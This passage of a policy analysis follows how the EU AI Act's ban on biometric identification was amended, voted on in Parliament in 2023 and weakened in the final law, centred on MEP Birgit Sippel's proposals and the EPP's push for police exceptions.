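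The wait could matter in Germany, where a draft law would introduce AI into migration administration. Tech Policy Press' *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns* reports doubts about whether offices can fully delete sensitive data once developers have used it to build a system. The refugee organisation Pro Asyl argues that the draft does not meet the standards for a fair procedure. German offices that put a high-risk system into service before December 2027 will have until August 2030 to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, unless they significantly change the system's design.

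## The June 2023 mandate, the failed EPP amendments and the final law

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees voted on the AI Act on 11 May 2023, eleven months after Sippel and her colleagues tabled their amendments. By then the groups' negotiators had agreed on a compromise text that met her main demand by banning live identification in publicly accessible spaces with no exceptions for the police. It also banned retrospective identification, but the police could use it to prosecute serious crimes if a court gave permission first.

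Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act'* reports that the EPP obtained that exception for investigators after the committee vote. The timing must be wrong, because Agence Europe's report on the vote itself, *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*, already describes the exception as part of the adopted text.

The EPP also wanted exceptions for live identification, so the committees voted on the biometric ban separately. They kept the ban, but published counts of the vote differ. The European Pirates (2023), Patrick Breyer's political family, reported "57:36:10", which in the usual order means 57 votes for the ban, 36 against and 10 abstentions. Agence Europe reported 58 for, 10 against and 36 abstentions. The Pirates' count is more plausible because 29 EPP members took part in the final vote that day. With only ten votes against,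 most of those members would have had to abstain on a ban their group opposed.

The committees then adopted the whole text by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes of 11 May 2023* (2023). Agence Europe counted 84 in favour. All 23 Social Democrats who took part, including Sippel, voted for the text. The roll call lists names only for this final vote, so it does not show how she voted on the biometric ban.

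By voting for the text, Sippel accepted less than she had asked for. Cornelia Ernst, a German member of The Left, voted against it and called the following month for a complete ban on both live and retrospective facial recognition. Ernst's position was closer to Sippel's amendment 1244 than the compromise was. But the text contained most of what Sippel had wanted on live identification, and her vote for it as a whole is poor evidence that she liked every part.

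### The EPP tries again

Patrick Breyer wrote on 7 June that members had until that day to table amendments for the plenary. The EPP again proposed amendments to allow police exceptions to the ban on live identification. Agence Europe reported that this surprised the other groups, because the EPP already had its concession on retrospective identification. Of the 29 EPP members in the committees' final vote, 26 had supported the text. Two of them, Geoffroy Didier and Jeroen Lenaers, now argued for changing it.

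Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member who had abstained in committee, rejected the charge of bad faith. He said in the plenary debate of 13 June that the EPP had asked for a separate vote in committee too, so everyone had known its view from the start. That is a fair answer to the charge that the group hid its position, but a less convincing one to the complaint that it was keeping one half of a deal and reopening the other.

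Schwab also said his group wanted only two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism. He left out a third, for suspects in offences punishable by at least three years in prison, which would have allowed by far the most searches. Didier listed this exception, and Lenaers also mentioned serious criminals.

According to the European Parliament's verbatim record, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Sippel neither spoke in the debate nor submitted a written statement. Petar Vitanov spoke for the Social Democrats, and his arguments differed somewhat from hers.

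Lenaers made the best case for the exceptions. He said that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing, so the police need every available tool. The figure, which covers only abductions that end in death, is a good reason to search quickly, but it does not show that live facial recognition would find the child in time. Didier was harsher and accused several left-wing groups of putting ideology before security.

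Vitanov had spoken before either of them. He expected the EPP to argue that the technology would catch criminals, and told a story about a Pentagon project to detect people with AI. Eight soldiers all got past the system, some by turning somersaults, others by hiding in cardboard boxes, and one by disguising himself as a fruit tree. Vitanov concluded that people who want to hide will manage it and that the innocent will suffer. The story is weak evidence against the exceptions, because the soldiers were evading software that detects people in general, whereas facial recognition compares faces, and because a kidnapped child is not trying to hide.

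Vitanov added that a flawed technology is flawed no matter who uses it. Better software would weaken this argument because it relies on the technology making errors. Sippel had said seven months earlier that she would reject biometric surveillance even if it made no errors.

Tudorache, the liberal co-rapporteur, said that Parliament did not want mass surveillance, social scoring or predictive policing, and added, "That's what China does, not us." Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP objected that opponents brought up China to silence legitimate concerns about security. He said that nobody was proposing Chinese methods, only specific exceptions under the European rule of law. He had a point, since the comparison with China hardly applies to a search that a judge has approved for one afternoon.

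Sergey Lagodinsky, the German Green who had spoken alongside Sippel in November 2022, told Schwab that Russian police had used facial recognition to pick people out in the metro and arrest them for political reasons, and that they too were applying criminal law. The danger he described is that a government can widen an exception by changing what counts as a crime. A fixed European list of offences limits that danger but does not remove it, because national courts and police still decide whom to suspect.

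The two camps did not match the political groups exactly. Rob Rooken, from the conservative ECR group, opposed both live and retrospective identification because he thought exceptions always lead to more exceptions. Mihai Tudose, a Romanian Social Democrat, wrote that the text did not always strike the best balance between human rights and the use of AI against crime and terrorism. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian liberal, wanted to allow live facial recognition for especially serious crimes, with a court's permission.

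Benifei, who had called for an end to the police exceptions since 2021, closed his side of the debate by defending the compromise. He said the police could still act "when the worst happens" by using retrospective identification under a judge's control. In the earlier example of a kidnapper taking a child through a station, officers could have searched that afternoon's recordings and perhaps learned which train the two had boarded, but they could not have set the cameras at the next station to raise an alarm when the child walked past. Benifei had therefore answered part of Lenaers's case, but he relied on an exception that amendment 1244 would have ruled out.

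### The vote of 14 June

HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 29 votes on parts of the AI Act before the final vote, ten of them on Article 5, which covers biometrics and the other prohibited practices.

Parliament rejected the EPP's exceptions and kept the ban on live identification by 335 votes to 235, according to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso's Euronews report, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*. It also rejected, by 327 votes to 233, an EPP recital stating that the technology's benefits could outweigh its risks in extraordinary circumstances.

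EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) gives the margins in the votes on biometrics as between 38 and 94. The vote on the recital fits that range exactly, but the 335 to 235 vote had a margin of 100, so one of the two accounts is slightly wrong, though either margin was enough to keep the ban. The EPP had fewer than 180 members, so more than 50 of the 235 votes came from other groups. Schwab was right when he told the chamber that support for exceptions went well beyond his own group.

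Parliament then adopted its mandate by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Press reports give only the totals, so they do not show how Sippel voted. Benifei told reporters that the EPP's attempt had "completely failed" and that it is better to respect pacts.

According to EDRi, the plenary left the committee text unchanged, so members who wanted a stricter law lost too. Some members from four groups, including the Social Democrats, had proposed a ban on automated behavioural surveillance in public spaces, in which software monitors a crowd and alerts the police to "abnormal" behaviour. France was planning similar surveillance for the 2024 Olympics. Parliament rejected the ban by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023).

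This left a gap in the mandate, because such software can work without identifying anyone, so a ban on identification does not cover it. Yet it treats everybody in a station as a possible suspect, which was Sippel's main objection to facial recognition.

### How much of her programme Parliament adopted

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of the committee text, and EDRi's account of the deal make it possible to compare the mandate with the amendments Sippel signed in 2022:

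| Subject | Amendments that Sippel signed | Mandate of June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in publicly accessible spaces | Prohibited, with no police exceptions (1237, 1244) | Prohibited, with no police exceptions |
| Retrospective identification | Prohibited (1244) | Prohibited, except for police prosecuting serious crimes with a court's permission |
| Identification by private operators in such spaces | Prohibited (1244) | Prohibited |
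| Selling identification systems | Prohibited (1244) | Not prohibited |
| Identification online and in private spaces | Prohibited (1237) | Outside the ban on live identification |
| Mass collection of faces for databases | Prohibited (1288) | Prohibited |
| Police use of private face databases | Prohibited (1316) | Not on the list of bans |
| Predicting crime from profiles or places | Prohibited (1222, 1307) | Prohibited |

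Sippel got what she wanted on the points about live identification that mattered most in the debate. Parliament removed the Commission's three exceptions and extended the ban from the police to everyone, which would have stopped a supermarket, for example, from using live facial recognition to look for known shoplifters. Members of several groups had proposed the same deletions, so the result does not prove that her amendments were decisive.

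Sippel's largest loss was on retrospective identification, which her version would have banned even when police were looking for a murderer on a recording. The mandate allowed it if police had both a serious crime to prosecute and a court's permission, so they could not have identified everyone filmed at a peaceful demonstration without meeting both conditions. This was still much stricter than the Commission's proposal, under which Article 5 did not restrict such searches at all. EDRi was also disappointed by the exception, and argued that searching recordings can do as much harm as watching people live.

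The compromise also made a ban on sales impractical. The same software can often search both live feeds and recordings, so if the police may use it on recordings, somebody must be allowed to sell it to them. EDRi described the ban on live identification as covering only use, while the bans on sorting people by sensitive characteristics and on reading their emotions also covered sales. A police force could therefore have owned software that it was allowed to use on recordings but not on live feeds. Outsiders would have found it difficult to check how the force was using it, a problem that amendment 1244 would have avoided.

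Parliament adopted one of Sippel's demands concerning the internet and left out two. It banned the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. It did not extend the ban on live identification to the internet, and neither Parliament's summary nor EDRi's list mentions a ban on police use of private databases. The ban on collecting images would partly limit such use, since a company that cannot gather them indiscriminately has less to offer the police. But the police could still have used private databases built in other ways.

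On predictive policing, Parliament went as far as the amendments Sippel had signed. Its ban covered predictions based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour, including software that rates individuals and software that marks neighbourhoods as likely crime scenes. Parliament's text also banned systems that sort people by characteristics such as race, religion or political orientation, as well as emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) explained that biometric systems outside the bans were generally to count as high-risk.

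On two smaller points, the mandate fell between the Commission's proposal and Sippel's amendments. It raised the maximum fine from 6% of a company's annual turnover to 7%, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Sippel had supported 10%. The mandate's first recital (European Parliament, 2024) begins with promoting trustworthy AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and moves the internal market, which the Commission had put first, to the end of the sentence. This is nearly the order proposed in Amendment 314.

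### The return of the police exceptions

The trilogue began on the evening of the plenary vote. The governments' position was even further from Sippel's than the Commission's had been. According to EDRi, the governments' text widened the exceptions and weakened the safeguards, although Austria and Germany openly disagreed with such broad use of biometric surveillance.

In December 2023 the negotiators agreed to restore exceptions for the police. Under Article 5 of the final Act, the police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain crimes. These are the Commission's three purposes, with tighter conditions.

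The exception for suspects changed the most. The final Act cuts the Commission's list of offences from 32 categories to 16 and raises the threshold from a maximum sentence of three years to four. The list no longer includes fraud or forgery, but it still includes armed robbery, so police looking for an armed robbery suspect at a railway station could still ask to scan the crowd.

The Act also sets deadlines that the Commission had left open. In an urgent case the police may start using the system before they have permission, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the court or independent authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are seeking, and they must first assess the effect on fundamental rights.

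Douwe Korff, a law professor whose analysis appears in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, accurately called the result only "an in-principle prohibition", subject to complex conditions and exceptions. The shorter list and the deadlines make misuse harder and partly address Breyer's warning that the exception for suspects would justify permanent surveillance. But the Act does not limit the number of authorisations, and better safeguards do not satisfy critics like Sippel, who object to the scanning itself.

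Parliament also lost on other points. Supermarkets and other private operators are again outside the ban on live identification, and retrospective identification is again classed as high-risk. Police searching recordings for a particular suspect must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, and the crime need not be serious. They need no authorisation to make an initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. These conditions will not apply before December 2027, because they belong to the high-risk rules that Parliament and the Council postponed in July 2026.

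The final law narrowed the ban on predictive policing to predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits, so the ban does not cover software that predicts where crime will happen. The law kept the ban on the untargeted collection of facial images.

Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 129 S&D members voted in favour, one abstained and ten did not vote. None voted against it, so Sippel did not either, even though the law contained the exceptions she had tried to delete.

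### The exceptions in national hands

Under the final Act, each government decides whether its police may use the exceptions. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports a warning that the rules could differ from country to country. Countries may also pass stricter laws than the Act, so a national parliament could still adopt the complete ban on police use that Sippel wanted.

In *Towards Ethical and Transparent Artificial Intelligence*, her later article for The European Files, Sippel turned to scrutinising how member states use the exceptions. This is more modest than abolishing the exceptions, but practical once they are law. The number of authorisations and the reasons for them will show whether live identification remains exceptional.

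Governments have meanwhile pressed for leeway to use the technology. In January 2026, Ireland led a letter, backed by 23 member states, asking the Commission to ensure that its AI Act guidelines did not undermine law enforcement. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*, named biometric identification as one of the uses at issue.

A German federal security package proposed in 2024 included biometric searches of the internet, in which the police compare a suspect's photograph with pictures online. The exceptions for live identification do not cover such searches, because the searches do not use a live camera feed in a public place. The ban on collecting faces indiscriminately, which Sippel had supported in amendment 1288, is more relevant. The police or a supplier could violate it if they had to build a large database of faces from the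 internet to make the searches work.
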